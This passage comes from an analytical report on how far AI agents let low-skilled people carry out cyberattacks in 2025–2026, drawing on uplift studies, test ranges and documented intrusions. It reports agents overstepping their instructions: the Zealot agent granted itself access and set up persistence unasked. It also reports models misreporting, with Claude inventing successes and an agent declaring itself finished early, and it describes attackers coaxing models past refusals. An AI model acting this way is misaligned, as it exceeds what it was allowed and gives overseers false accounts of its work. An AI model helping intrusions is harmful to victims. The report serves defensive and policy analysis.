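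AI helped novices most with the first questions in a chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that the models gave people some basic skills, or the motivation to carry on, more than they improved performance throughout. Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster, but these differences were not significant either. The comparison also leaves out people who didn't finish, and those who finish with AI may differ from those who finish without it.

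The models' safeguards also hindered participants. Half of those with AI had a model refuse to answer at some point, and 40 percent of that half, or about a fifth of everyone with AI, needed at least three follow-ups.

The trial ended in the same month as Unit 42's claim and gives it little support. But its participants used AI as a chatbot, whereas GTG-1002 had used an agent. In the spring, RAND's researchers tested agents on the same challenges. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, ran Claude Code with two models available in April 2026, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The trial's participants had struggled with the harder challenges for eight hours, even with chatbots.

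The researchers gave the agents simple instructions that drew on no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and stepped in mainly when a process got stuck. They concluded that anyone who could install Claude Code could now do these tasks. That seems a reasonable inference for these tasks, but no novices took part, so the study didn't measure how much AI helps them. Nobody was defending the systems, and one model had an easier job because a different model had already made progress on the same system.

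Other comparisons of people with and without AI are harder to interpret. In November 2025, Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking exercises, held a three-day, 36-challenge competition called NeuroGrid. According to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, about 73 percent of 120 teams with AI agents solved at least one challenge, against 46 percent of 958 human-only teams. The 27-point difference may not be due to the agents, because teams registered for one group or the other, and those with agents may have been better or more determined to begin with.

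Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* reports a headline solve rate 3.2 times as high for teams with AI as for teams without it. Among teams that completed at least one challenge, the rate was 1.7 times as high. Much of the larger figure therefore comes from teams that solved nothing, some of which may hardly have tried.

Accounts of the competition also differ on who gained most. Help Net Security reported that lower-ranked teams had the largest advantage in solve rates, while IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reported big productivity gains for experienced teams and weaker outcomes for less-skilled ones. They may be using different measures, since Hack The Box found that elite teams were 4.1 times faster with AI, compared with 1.4 times for teams overall. A team's final rank also doesn't measure how skilled it was beforehand.

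Few studies have tested true novices. Schachner and Wachter (2026) followed an undergraduate with no hacking experience who used an agent framework to attempt benchmarks from a national competition. A case study of one student can show where a beginner gets stuck but can't give a success rate. In *Skill or Shortcut?*, Kearns, Jones and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University examined six years of data from a student hacking competition. The median time to solve a first hard challenge had fallen to five minutes by 2026, and they argue that students can now get the right answer without building the skill. The data are observational, so other changes over the six years could explain part of the pattern.

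*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) tested agents against ten professionals on a live university network, and the best agent finished ahead of nine of them. The study did not measure how much better a person would do with AI. In biology, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compares experts, novices without AI, novices with AI and models alone, which shows how much of a model's ability a novice can use. No published cyber study seems to have made the same comparison with the agents of late 2026.

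### What models can do by themselves

Finding weaknesses used to be among the scarcest skills in hacking, and models have become good at it. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on 226 challenges that used real, current software and hardware with no planted flaws. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra found several zero-days (flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about), including one in a widely used database system. But it failed most of the medium and hard challenges and solved none in the most difficult category.

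OpenAI placed Astra in its "Critical" category for cyber risk, OODAloop reported in September 2026. OpenAI says a model reaches that threshold if it can develop working zero-day exploits in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Irregular, however, concluded that the abilities it saw "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". OpenAI and Irregular may mean different things by "hardened", but ordinary criminals rarely need to attack the best-defended systems.

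AI has replaced skill in writing and adapting code more completely than any other attacker skill. On Irregular's short, well-defined tasks in finding and exploiting flaws, Astra had a 100 percent success rate and GPT-5.6 Sol had 85 percent. Sperisen and colleagues point out that an unskilled attacker once needed a better programmer to prepare code even for a known flaw, and that Claude Code can now write and run such code on demand. An attacker exploiting known flaws in unpatched systems may now need to do little more than ask the AI.

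Working inside a network is harder because the attacker has to combine many steps. Tests of single skills don't show whether a model can connect them, so AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated company network in which an attack takes 32 steps. No model had completed it before April 2026. The table gives AISI's results since then, including those in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* and *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

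| Reported | Model | Simulated network | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | First completion by any model |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 attempts |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 attempts |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 attempts |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | No successes |
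| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | Every completed run |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | Every completed run |

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower have few defences, and attacks on them begin with the intruder already inside. Zero Energy is much harder. It represents a company doing sensitive research, with separate corporate, management and research systems, and AISI didn't plant a route through it. The agents started with a connection to the network but no account on its Windows systems, and had to gain administrative control of the research systems. AISI gave them no directions beyond that goal. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the agents formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools. The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168.

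Several of these conditions favoured the agents. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' protections, and nobody was watching the network. A mistake in the router's settings also let the agents reach protected systems directly, although AISI had intended them to break into the outer ones first. But Zero Energy lacked the old and forgotten machines that make many real networks easier to attack. The result is strong evidence that a model can supply most of the knowledge an attacker needs inside a Windows network, but AISI didn't measure how much a person would gain from using one.

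AI agents have quickly become better at recovering from errors, but their results are still inconsistent. On Irregular's ten long scenarios, which require a model to plan, adapt and recover from failures, Astra succeeded 59 percent of the time on average, up from 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It solved nine of the ten at least once, so it often failed at scenarios it could complete on another try. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a June study of agents in simulated networks, also found that results varied across repeated runs. Some agents give up early. In the comparison with professionals, one agent reported that it was finished in under 20 minutes, while the people kept finding flaws throughout the time they had. A person may still need to notice when an agent has stopped too soon or is stuck, though this takes less expertise than doing the work.

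Models have made much less progress at staying undetected. In Irregular's evasion tests, Astra scored 52 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol 51 percent, though Astra pulled ahead in every other area. The agents in *AgentCyberRange* triggered honeypots, decoy systems meant to catch intruders, and left warning signs when defences were active. The models got past some automated protection on Zero Energy's machines, but Zero Energy had no security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches a network and responds to alerts. AISI noted that its earlier simulated networks didn't penalize a model for setting off alerts. An agent that set off many alerts could therefore get a perfect score there, even though a well-monitored company might remove it from its network within minutes.

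Most tests don't measure how well AI can choose targets, because the testers choose them. An agent can scan for vulnerable machines, but deciding which organization is worth attacking requires knowing something about what it owns and what it would pay to protect. Ersin Uzun, a security researcher at the Rochester Institute of Technology, told Communications of the ACM for its article *AI Empowers Novices to Launch Cyberattacks* that attacks on industrial control systems need deep knowledge of the particular site, which AI tools may lack. Such knowledge matters less to a criminal who will take any victim.

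To make money from access, attackers must do work that no hacking benchmark measures. A ransomware gang has to negotiate, receive the payment and launder it. It also has to restore the victim's files, or later victims will have no reason to pay. An analyst told Axios (*AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier*, 2026) that an AI-run extortion attempt found by the security firm Sysdig left the data unrecoverable and may have used a payment address that the model invented. Those two errors would keep a technically successful attack from making money.

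Attackers who use AI also need a capable model that will carry out their requests. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving prohibited cyber help, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Attackers can instead use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer monitoring them. On AISI's internal tests in 2025, such models were 6 to 10 months behind the best ones. AISI later measured smaller gaps, but warned that open-weight models might not match more recent jumps in capability as quickly. What a beginner can do with AI therefore lags behind what the best model can do in a laboratory by an uncertain number of months.

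### How scale can make up for unreliability

An unreliable agent can still be useful to an attacker with many targets. Suppose an attack has six stages and an agent gets through each one half the time. If success at one stage doesn't change the odds at another, the chance of completing all six is 0.5^6, or about 1.6 percent. An attacker who sends the agent against 400 organizations can still expect about six successes. At 95 percent per stage, the chance of completing all six rises to about 74 percent, and the attacker can expect roughly 294 successes.

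Small improvements in each stage therefore greatly improve the chance that the whole attack succeeds. An agent that can try each stage twice, with a 50 percent chance of success each time, gets through a stage 75 percent of the time and completes about 18 percent of its attacks, more than ten times as many as with one try per stage. Recovering from errors matters so much for this reason, but it only works if the failed try doesn't alert anyone.

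One difficult stage can also hold back an otherwise capable person. Someone who succeeds at each of five stages 95 percent of the time, but at the sixth only 5 percent of the time, will complete about 4 percent of attacks. If AI raises the success rate at the sixth stage to 95 percent, they will complete about 74 percent. Aguirre and colleagues recommend measuring uplift at such bottlenecks, and Irregular's *Offense at Scale* argues that the danger comes when AI makes the hardest parts of an attack cheap enough to use widely. Both arguments apply even if no model can run the whole attack.

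The stages of a real attack aren't independent, largely because an organization that is careless about one defence is often careless about others. Suppose an agent passes each stage 90 percent of the time at half of its targets and 10 percent of the time at the rest. The average is still 50 percent per stage, but about 27 percent of attacks succeed instead of 1.6 percent. Nearly all the victims are in the weaker half. Against a target in the stronger half, the chance of success is one in a million, and repeating the attack 400 times would hardly help. Scale therefore helps criminals who don't care whom they rob more than it helps spies who need one particular organization.

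The attempts aren't independent either, because copies of the same agent tend to make the same mistakes and leave similar traces. A defender who recognizes one attempt can warn other defenders, and the company that provides the model can stop every attempt at once by closing the attacker's account. If the agent invents successes, as Claude did for GTG-1002, someone also has to pick six real break-ins out of a much longer list of claimed ones.

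### Kits and hired services before AI

There is a good case that criminals had stopped needing special skills long before they had language models. According to Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, a few fairly skilled hackers built their own tools in the 1980s, but by the 1990s beginners were using other people's tools, which they barely understood. These customers needed so much help that sellers found it more profitable to run the tools themselves and sell the result, a model known as cybercrime-as-a-service. One group could specialize in breaking in and another in renting out networks of hijacked computers, and people with almost no technical skill could carry out some of the steps.

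If this is the baseline, a beginner with AI should be compared with a beginner who has a kit, a hired service and advice from a forum. Hughes and colleagues searched a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels for signs of a difference. They found that AI mostly helped people who could already program, and mostly with ordinary coding. Low-skilled users got little from AI coding tools and preferred ready-made scripts. AI was more useful for running fake accounts and writing fraudulent messages, where automation was already common.

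The researchers thought AI might eventually let one person run a "cybercrime-gang-in-a-box", but they had seen little evidence of such disruption so far. Their material covers what people in the underground discussed, not how often their attacks succeeded, and it leaves out states and serious organized crime. They published in March 2026, a month before Sperisen and colleagues' agents solved the challenges that people using chatbots had failed to solve.

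The UK's National Cyber Security Centre made a similar argument in November, when much better agents were available. It reported a marked rise in attacks using AI, but said the agents' tools "provide no new capability the typical threat actor would have access to", according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The agents exploited familiar weaknesses with software originally designed for authorized security testing.

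This is a strong objection to the words "no longer" in the January claim. For crude attacks on large numbers of victims, the skill barrier was already low, and AI may help attackers only slightly more than a good kit does. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) that the gap had been changing for decades and that AI was changing it faster. Berkman Klein Center's *Once, cyber-attacks required great skill. AI is changing that* (2026) quotes him as saying that today's models "all do better in the hands of skilled attackers".

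The objection is weaker for attacks that require the intruder to adapt. A kit's author has to anticipate the systems it will be used against. If a victim's network differs from what the author expected, the buyer needs skill or has to hire another specialist. The agents in Zero Energy had no prepared route through the network and worked out their own.

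## Have people with little skill carried out serious attacks with AI?

Yes, this has happened in at least one well-documented case. Early in 2026, a person or small group with limited technical ability used AI to get into more than 600 firewalls and, through them, into the internal networks of several organizations. In most of the other serious cases, the operator was already skilled or investigators could not tell how skilled the operator was. Most of the attackers who clearly had little skill did not do much damage.

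### Extortion and ransomware in 2025

Three months before Anthropic disclosed GTG-1002, its *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) described a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and demand money. The attacks potentially affected at least 17 organizations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal threatened to publish the stolen data rather than encrypting the victims' files, as ransomware does.

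Claude scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weak points, collected credentials, disguised malicious programs and helped the operator move through networks. It also sorted the stolen data, which included patient information and export-controlled defence documents, and studied the victims' finances to work out how much to demand. The ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, though the report elsewhere mentions some above $500,000. Anthropic banned the accounts and doesn't say whether anyone paid.

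This operator seems to have known how to hack. Anthropic calls the operation "sophisticated", and the operator had given Claude a file of preferred methods, with detailed attack procedures and a way of ranking targets, though a beginner could have copied such a file. Jacob Klein of Anthropic also described the operator as already skilled, according to OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. He told The Verge that an attack like this would once have taken a team of sophisticated people, and that one sophisticated person could now do it with AI agents.

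The same report has a better example of a criminal with little skill. A seller based in the UK had offered ransomware on criminal forums since at least January 2025, for $400 to $1,200 depending on the package. Anthropic judged that without Claude, this person could not write the encryption or the features that hide the software from security products. The software was capable, but Anthropic reports no attack in which anyone used it. A buyer would still have to get into a victim's network.

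A person who relies on AI for code may still be able to write it themselves. Another malware author in the report, a Russian speaker, also depended heavily on Claude for programming but showed strong knowledge of the inner workings of Windows. Anthropic labeled both cases "no-code malware".

Anthropic's strongest statement about skill in the report concerns North Korean workers who used false identities to hold remote programming jobs abroad, a case that involved no hacking. Anthropic said they seemed unable to write code or fix errors without Claude, and that AI had "effectively removed" the need for years of training. If so, a skill barrier has disappeared for some paid technical work. However, most of this work was building the visible parts of websites for employers who wanted it to succeed, while an intruder has to work in an unfamiliar network whose owners are trying to keep intruders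 out.

### The attacker who reached 600 firewalls

The strongest example in support of Unit 42's January claim is an attack that was under way when Unit 42 reportedly made it. From 11 January to 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries, according to AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026). A firewall controls traffic between an organization's network and the internet. Its settings can contain passwords and a description of the network behind it, so each device gave the attacker a good start on getting into that network.

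The firewalls' owners had left the administration pages open to the internet, with weak passwords and no second login check. Amazon's investigators saw no sign that the attacker had exploited a flaw in the firewalls themselves. AI helped the attacker write scripts to find these devices and organize the stolen settings. It also produced step-by-step attack plans with estimated success rates. In one case, the attacker gave a model the full layout of a victim's internal network and asked how to reach more of it.

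The attacker did serious harm. They took over the systems that manage user accounts at several organizations and, in confirmed cases, copied every credential stored there. They also targeted backup servers. Attackers often do this before deploying ransomware, because a victim with working backups has less reason to pay. AWS doesn't report that any ransomware followed.

AWS rated the attacker's technical ability as low to medium. The attacker could run standard tools but couldn't fix an exploit that failed, or improvise when a network differed from the AI's plan. The attacker's notes record repeated failures against systems that owners had patched or closed off, and describe one victim's main systems as "well-protected". After such failures, the attacker usually moved on to an easier target. AWS could see this because the attacker had left plans, stolen data and source code on a publicly accessible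 server.

The attacker had limited skill and did real harm on a large scale, but the case does not show that criminals need no special skills. Someone of low to medium ability who can run standard hacking tools is not a beginner. The attack also affected fewer organizations than firewalls, because some organizations had several. Attackers could guess weak passwords on exposed devices long before language models existed. AI probably made more difference inside the networks, where the attacker needed a plan for each victim.

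AWS believes the operation would once have required a larger and more skilled team. CRN's *AI Let ‘Unsophisticated’ Hacker Breach 600 Fortinet Firewalls, AWS Says* quotes Amazon's chief security officer making a narrower claim, that AI was making "certain types of attacks" more accessible to less sophisticated people. The word "unsophisticated" in CRN's headline comes from AWS, but it is a little harsher than the rating of low to medium.

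By contrast, Unit 42's "vibe extortion" case, published the same month, involved a drunk extortionist whose AI-written threat had no technical depth. Infosecurity Magazine reported neither a payment nor a break-in. Unit 42's researchers said AI hadn't made the attacker smarter but "made them look professional enough to be dangerous".

### One person doing the work of a team

The largest theft in these cases was from the Mexican government. A single operator broke into nine agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, according to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026). Check Point's *AI attacks are no longer experimental* reports that the security firm Gambit uncovered the breach. The operator accessed tax records, patient files and electoral systems, and Check Point puts the total at 400 million records.

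Claude Code did most of the breaking in, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 analysed the stolen data and produced new tasks for Claude. Researchers later recovered the operator's servers, which held records of 1,088 prompts and the 5,317 commands that AI executed in response, about five per prompt. These records are much better documentation than Anthropic published for GTG-1002.

Check Point Research argued in May that one operator could now have "the operational footprint of an advanced team". A team can do more work than one person, and AI agents clearly help with that. But a team also brings together specialists. Someone who is good at attacking websites but knows little about internal networks would once have needed a colleague who understood them. If a model can supply that knowledge, it lowers the skill barrier, because people with only some of the necessary skills can carry out attacks they couldn't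 manage alone before.

It doesn't follow that a person with none of those skills could have done the same. Gambit found that a single operator was responsible, but Check Point Research's account of the breach doesn't assess how skilled that person was. Some of the coverage didn't distinguish between working alone and lacking skill. The Spanish-language outlet The Standard CIO said the report's main conclusion was that criminals with relatively limited resources could now run such operations, but an expert working alone also has limited resources, at least in staff.

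A Check Point investigation shows how much AI can do for an expert. In January 2026 its researchers found VoidLink, a malicious software framework for Linux machines, and at first thought a coordinated team had spent months on it. Files that the developer had accidentally exposed showed that one person had built it with a commercial AI programming tool. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) estimates that the work would normally have taken three teams 30 weeks. The developer produced more than 88,000 lines of code in under a week by combining deep security knowledge with careful written specifications for the AI. The digest contrasts this with most of the AI use Check Point saw on criminal forums, where people typed requests for malware as if into a search engine and got fairly unsophisticated results.

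### The Latin American attacks and other cases from late 2026

In September 2026, Unit 42 described two clusters of attacks on Latin American organizations. Investigators group attacks into a cluster when the attacks share methods or equipment. One cluster affected a Mexican transport organization, along with federal ministries and municipal water utilities in Mexico and Ecuador. The other targeted Brazil's financial sector.

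The Mexican attackers had trouble with a standard task. During the April compromise of the transport organization, they failed several times to copy the database of account passwords. They eventually succeeded after working through a numbered series of scripts, each correcting something in the one before, but then had difficulty connecting to the server where they wanted to send the data. Unit 42 thought the repeated corrections were consistent with someone using a language model, and one of the attackers' servers hosted a chat interface for such models. This makes AI use likely, but people also number their scripts when they fix them by hand.

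Unit 42 drew on Gambit's report about the breach of the nine Mexican agencies and seems to have treated that breach as earlier activity in the same cluster. If so, the government breach and the transport attack shouldn't count as two independent cases. It would also mean that the attackers whose operation Check Point compared to the work of an advanced team in February were struggling to copy a password database in April.

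The Brazilian attackers look more capable, though they also made many mistakes. They got in through an email with a fake résumé attached, and used remote-control malware they had apparently built themselves. They then tried nine versions of a traffic-relaying tool in two hours, probably because the earlier ones had failed. Unit 42 again inferred AI use from traces, including attack scripts with adjectives such as "creative" and "careful" in their file names. It described AI here as helping attackers who could already deploy custom malware. Unit 42 doesn't say how much data either group took.

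Unit 42's *Next Exploit Opportunities* (2026) covers an October case in which a criminal used AI to help with credential theft, the copying of a database and plans for fraud against internet telephone services. These crimes require different knowledge, and a model can supply some of what each requires. But experienced criminals also commit different kinds of crime, so the range doesn't show that this one was a beginner.

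People who rely on AI agents to carry out attacks may still be skilled hackers. The attacker behind the campaign against more than 400 targets, which Piazza had described in the summer, left almost everything to an AI agent. Yet Piazza called this person a "self-described binary security researcher", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits*. Binary research means looking for flaws in compiled programs, which is among the more demanding kinds of hacking.

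Ransomware attackers have adopted agents too. Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools*, published on 3 November, described an attack in which a person did some parts and an AI agent did others. It was the first such hybrid attack that the security company Bitdefender had investigated. This split could help a beginner with the hard parts or spare an expert the dull ones.

### What the attackers asked AI to do

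AI programming tools keep logs of what users ask for, and the security company Cisco's Talos research team had collected many of these logs from attackers. They are more direct evidence than the traces in a victim's network that investigators usually have to work from. Cisco Talos' *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* (2026) concluded in August that an attacker's existing skill largely determines how much they can do with AI. The table gives five of its cases.

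| Operator | Skill, as Cisco Talos judged it | What AI did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder of a tool for flooding targets with traffic | Little understanding of programming | Wrote the tool, then resisted further requests | Seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android TVs |
| Sender of bulk email | Intermediate to advanced with email, novice to intermediate as a developer | Built and maintained the mailing system | Email authentication never worked, and Gmail limited the messages |
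| Collector of passwords and access keys | Intermediate at running attacks, novice to intermediate as a developer | Helped turn public research into an automated attack | Data from 54 targets |
| Cryptocurrency miner | Intermediate operator, novice to intermediate as a developer | Managed servers, with no proven role in the mining software | Up to 582 machines mining at once |
| Tester of Brazilian websites, possibly with permission for some | Junior to intermediate in security, weaker as a developer | Executed more than 500 commands | About 1.9 million password guesses, none correct |

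Several of these people were much better at running an operation than at programming. The password collector knew how to assemble a long list of targets, manage fast scanners and organize the results, while AI helped with the software. The code had mistakes, duplicated parts and features that didn't work as advertised, but it worked well enough to steal data from dozens of systems.

Knowing the trade also helped people notice when AI was wrong. The bulk-email sender questioned a report that all 2,050 messages had arrived. Anyone used to sending mail to old addresses would expect some to bounce, even without knowing how to program. The sender then had AI look for the error. Often, AI had introduced such errors itself earlier.

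People who knew neither trade got much less. Some asked AI to find any serious flaws so they could claim the rewards companies pay for reporting them. They gave it little direction and became frustrated when it found nothing. Cisco Talos thought their reports were probably of low value and that they wouldn't be able to answer questions about them. The traffic-flooding tool is a partial exception. Its builder understood little of the code but still had something that could do damage, although every repair depended on persuading the model to continue.

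### Why it is hard to tell how skilled an attacker was

Investigators have often judged attackers by the quality of their software, and AI makes this much less reliable. AWS recognized AI-written code partly by its pointless comments and poor handling of unusual cases. These flaws suggest that nobody refined the model's output, but an expert in a hurry might also leave them in. The opposite error occurred with VoidLink, whose well-organized code made one person look like a team.

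Logs of what people ask are better evidence of their skill, particularly when they ask about basics. The tester of Brazilian websites repeatedly asked how to run the code that AI had written, which an experienced programmer wouldn't need to do. A short instruction to fix whatever is broken is much weaker evidence, because it could come from a beginner who doesn't know what is wrong or an expert who doesn't want to spend time looking.

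The known cases are also an unrepresentative sample. Check Point Research noted that every operation in its May digest was discovered through the attackers' mistakes or monitoring by AI companies, not the victims' defences. AWS and Unit 42 learned much of what they know from servers that attackers had left open. Careful attackers, and those who run a model on their own machines, are less likely to appear in these reports.

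Researchers who find only the attackers who leave their files exposed can greatly overestimate the share who are novices. Suppose 100 novices and 100 experts attack with AI, and 20 percent of the novices but only 2 percent of the experts leave their files exposed. Researchers would find 20 novices and 2 experts, so about 91 percent of the cases they studied would involve novices, even though novices made up only half of the attackers.

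Carelessness is also a poor measure of technical ability. Unit 42 treated the Mexican group's exposed server as a sign of inexperience, which it may have been, but VoidLink's highly skilled developer also exposed files. Concealing a break-in takes different skills from carrying one out, and many of these attackers did their damage before anyone found their servers.

Other sources of cases have different gaps. Palo Alto Networks says its incident response cases had all become serious enough for the victim's security operations center to ask for help, so attacks that failed early are missing. AI companies also see failed attempts, but only by people using their own models. Nobody can therefore say what share of unskilled people who attempt a serious attack with AI succeed. The cases also don't show what the same people would have achieved without AI, so the controlled studies of uplift are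 still needed.

These problems mostly affect estimates of how common low-skilled attackers are. They matter less to whether such people can do serious harm, because one good case would show that they can. The firewall attacker is such a case, unless AWS badly misjudged the attacker's skill despite having access to their notes and seeing where they failed.

### Has AI removed the barrier, lowered it or moved it?

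The cases support the claim that AI has lowered the skill barrier, especially for attacks on poorly defended organizations. The firewall attacker got much further than their ability would suggest, but only where owners had left systems poorly secured. If AI had removed the barrier, some people who struggle with the basics should be getting into well-defended networks, but no documented attacker clearly fits that description.

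The skills an attacker needs have also changed. Programming ability matters much less than it did, but it still helps to know which targets are worth the effort, what a plausible result looks like and how to make money from it. AI can also do part of this work, as the ransom demands in the 17-organization case show, but the operator in that case had given Claude detailed methods to follow.

Some of the skill needed for an attack has moved to people who sell finished services. EvilTokens, a phishing platform described in Check Point Research's May digest, uses AI to read a victim's stolen emails, pick out payments and the people who approve them, and draft fraudulent messages in the victim's own style. It also translates the stolen emails for criminals who don't speak English. The customer doesn't need to know anything about AI. Criminals could already buy attacks they didn't understand, but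 they had to work out whom to deceive and how, and this service now does some of that for them.

The cases so far therefore best support the view that AI has lowered the skill barrier rather than removed it, though that could soon be out of date. The firewall and Mexican government attacks took place before any model had completed AISI's simulated company network. Investigators also often need months to find and describe an operation, so the first attacks by beginners using the models of late 2026 may already have happened but not yet been reported.

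## How much of an attack can AI run without people?

By late 2026, AI could run most of an intrusion once a person had chosen the target and started the attack. The best real example is a set of 25 operations that Unit 42 reported in November. Some of them probably went from the first probe to stolen data with no human decision in between. In the other successful attacks whose details are public, people still carried out or directed important parts of the attack.

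### Four levels of autonomy

People use "autonomous" for very different amounts of AI control. The table lists four levels, with an example of each from the cases and tests described so far.

| Level | What AI does | What people do during the attack | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Advice | Answers questions and writes plans or scripts | Carry out every step | The "vibe extortion" script |
| 2. Directed execution | Runs commands | Decide what to do next, step by step | The Mexican government breach, with about five commands per prompt |
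| 3. Supervised stages | Completes whole stages | Approve the move from one stage to the next | GTG-1002 |
| 4. Full autonomy | Chooses and executes every stage | Nothing after the start | AISI's agents in the simulated Zero Energy network |

GTG-1002 belongs at level 3 because its operators approved the main steps. Level 4 is the strict sense of a fully AI-driven attack.

The scale covers only the attack lifecycle, not what people do beforehand, such as building the software and choosing a victim, or afterwards, such as demanding a ransom. An attack could therefore reach level 4 and still need an expert to prepare it.

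The scale also measures how much attackers had AI do, which may be less than it could have done. An attacker might approve each stage because the agent would otherwise fail, or because they risk arrest and want to keep control.

### Unit 42's laboratory attacks

In May 2025, Palo Alto Networks announced that Unit 42 had simulated a ransomware attack using AI at every stage. The attack took 25 minutes from the first compromise to exfiltration. The announcement described a framework with a separate agent for each stage, such as studying the target, getting in or taking the data. Most of the examples were hypothetical. In one, an agent uses a company's job advertisements to work out which business software the company uses, then finds a test server running that software.

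The company called this a hundredfold increase in speed, comparing the 25 minutes with the two days that real attackers took on average in 2024 to remove data after getting in. This is a poor comparison because real attackers may wait for the weekend, sell their access to someone else or move slowly to avoid notice. In one in five of Unit 42's real cases, attackers removed the data in less than an hour. The simulation was at most 2.4 times as fast as those attacks.

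Palo Alto Networks said its framework could execute attacks with "minimal input from the attacker", which implies that some human input was still needed. It didn't describe the simulated victim's defences or say how many attempts the researchers made. The demonstration therefore belongs around level 3 or 4. The company conceded in the same announcement that AI was still "an amplifier for traditional attack techniques".

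Unit 42 gave a much fuller account of its second demonstration, Zealot, in a post that SC Media's *AI-driven cloud attacks reach ‘functional’ maturity, says Unit 42* dates to 23 April 2026. Zealot is a team of agents for attacking cloud systems, the rented computers and storage that many companies use instead of their own. A supervisor agent directs three specialists, which handle networks, web applications and cloud accounts. Only the supervisor sees everything the team has found. It gives one specialist a short instruction, receives the findings and decides which specialist should act next. Unit 42 had found that agents without a supervisor were hard to control and tended to repeat or undo each other's work.

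The researchers put Zealot on a machine in an isolated Google Cloud environment, where they had planted weaknesses, and told it to steal sensitive data from a database. Zealot found a neighbouring network, broke into a web application there and stole a credential. The credential let it see a dataset labelled "production" but not open it. Zealot copied the data into new storage and, when it couldn't read the copy either, gave itself permission to do so.

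Zealot took only two to three minutes to get from initial access to the stolen data, according to Dark Reading's *'Zealot' Shows What AI's Capable of in Staged Cloud Attack*. That time excludes the search that came before and reveals little about the attempts that went badly, when an agent would get stuck examining an address that a person could see at once was irrelevant. SecurityWeek's *AI Can Autonomously Hack Cloud Systems With Minimal Oversight* noted that these loops wasted resources until human operators intervened. Zealot was therefore a little short of level 4, at least in those runs.

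In one run, an agent set up a way to get back into a machine later, though nobody had asked it to. Unit 42 saw this as a shift toward "emergent intelligence". That seems too strong, since keeping access is a standard part of an intrusion and hacking manuals cover it extensively. But the run does show that a person who sets only the goal has limited control over how the agent reaches it.

Both demonstrations were laboratory tests rather than real attacks. Unit 42 had planted weaknesses for Zealot to find, whereas a real company may have left no usable route to its data. Unit 42 also doesn't mention anyone trying to stop the agents. Researchers can restart freely after a failure, while a failed break-in may alert the victim. Laboratory tests do provide a complete record of who decided what, which investigators of real attacks usually have to infer from traces.

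### An agent that chose what to attack

The campaign against more than 400 targets is an exception, because the attacker's agent exposed the records. The attacker, based in Zhuhai, China, ran the Chinese model DeepSeek inside an open-source agent framework and sent it commands through Telegram. One of those commands led the agent to start a file server, which exposed the target lists and session logs to Unit 42.

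In one session, on 7 May 2026, an agent worked with very little direction. It began with a known flaw in a program for building AI applications and found 84 exposed copies of the program. Only one looked vulnerable, and its settings blocked the attack. The agent concluded that the program wasn't worth more effort. It then compared 10 product families, looked for popular published attack code, and switched to a program for automating office work.

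More than 25,000 systems in China were running the second program. The agent sampled about 100 of them, probed roughly 40 and found three with vulnerable versions. But the attack needed a page that anyone could use without logging in, and none of the three had one. A scan of more than 50 others, the last step in the recovered log, found none either.

Unit 42 recovered no instruction from the attacker after the first. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* goes further and says the operator had "sent one instruction over Telegram and walked away". The operator may have done so, or may have sent later instructions that the logs didn't preserve.

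The agent was working at level 4 if nobody intervened, but none of its autonomous runs fully compromised a target. The confirmed harm came from attacks that the attacker ran by hand, which took data from three organizations and let them run commands on 11 other systems. The attacker may have had some help from AI with the manual attacks too, since the folders where they developed attack code contained signs of a coding assistant.

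Unit 42 nevertheless concluded that the attacker had "a functional, end-to-end autonomous offensive capability". That is hard to accept because the agent never got far enough to attempt lateral movement or exfiltration. Unit 42's better argument is that the attacks narrowly failed, because particular settings stopped them and systems with weaker settings would have been vulnerable. The agent had checked well under 1 percent of the systems it could have tried.

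Unit 42 also estimated that the agent did in minutes targeting work that would take people hundreds of hours. That estimate seems high for a search that probed about 40 systems, even counting the work of comparing products. Ordinary scanning software could also have done much of the probing.

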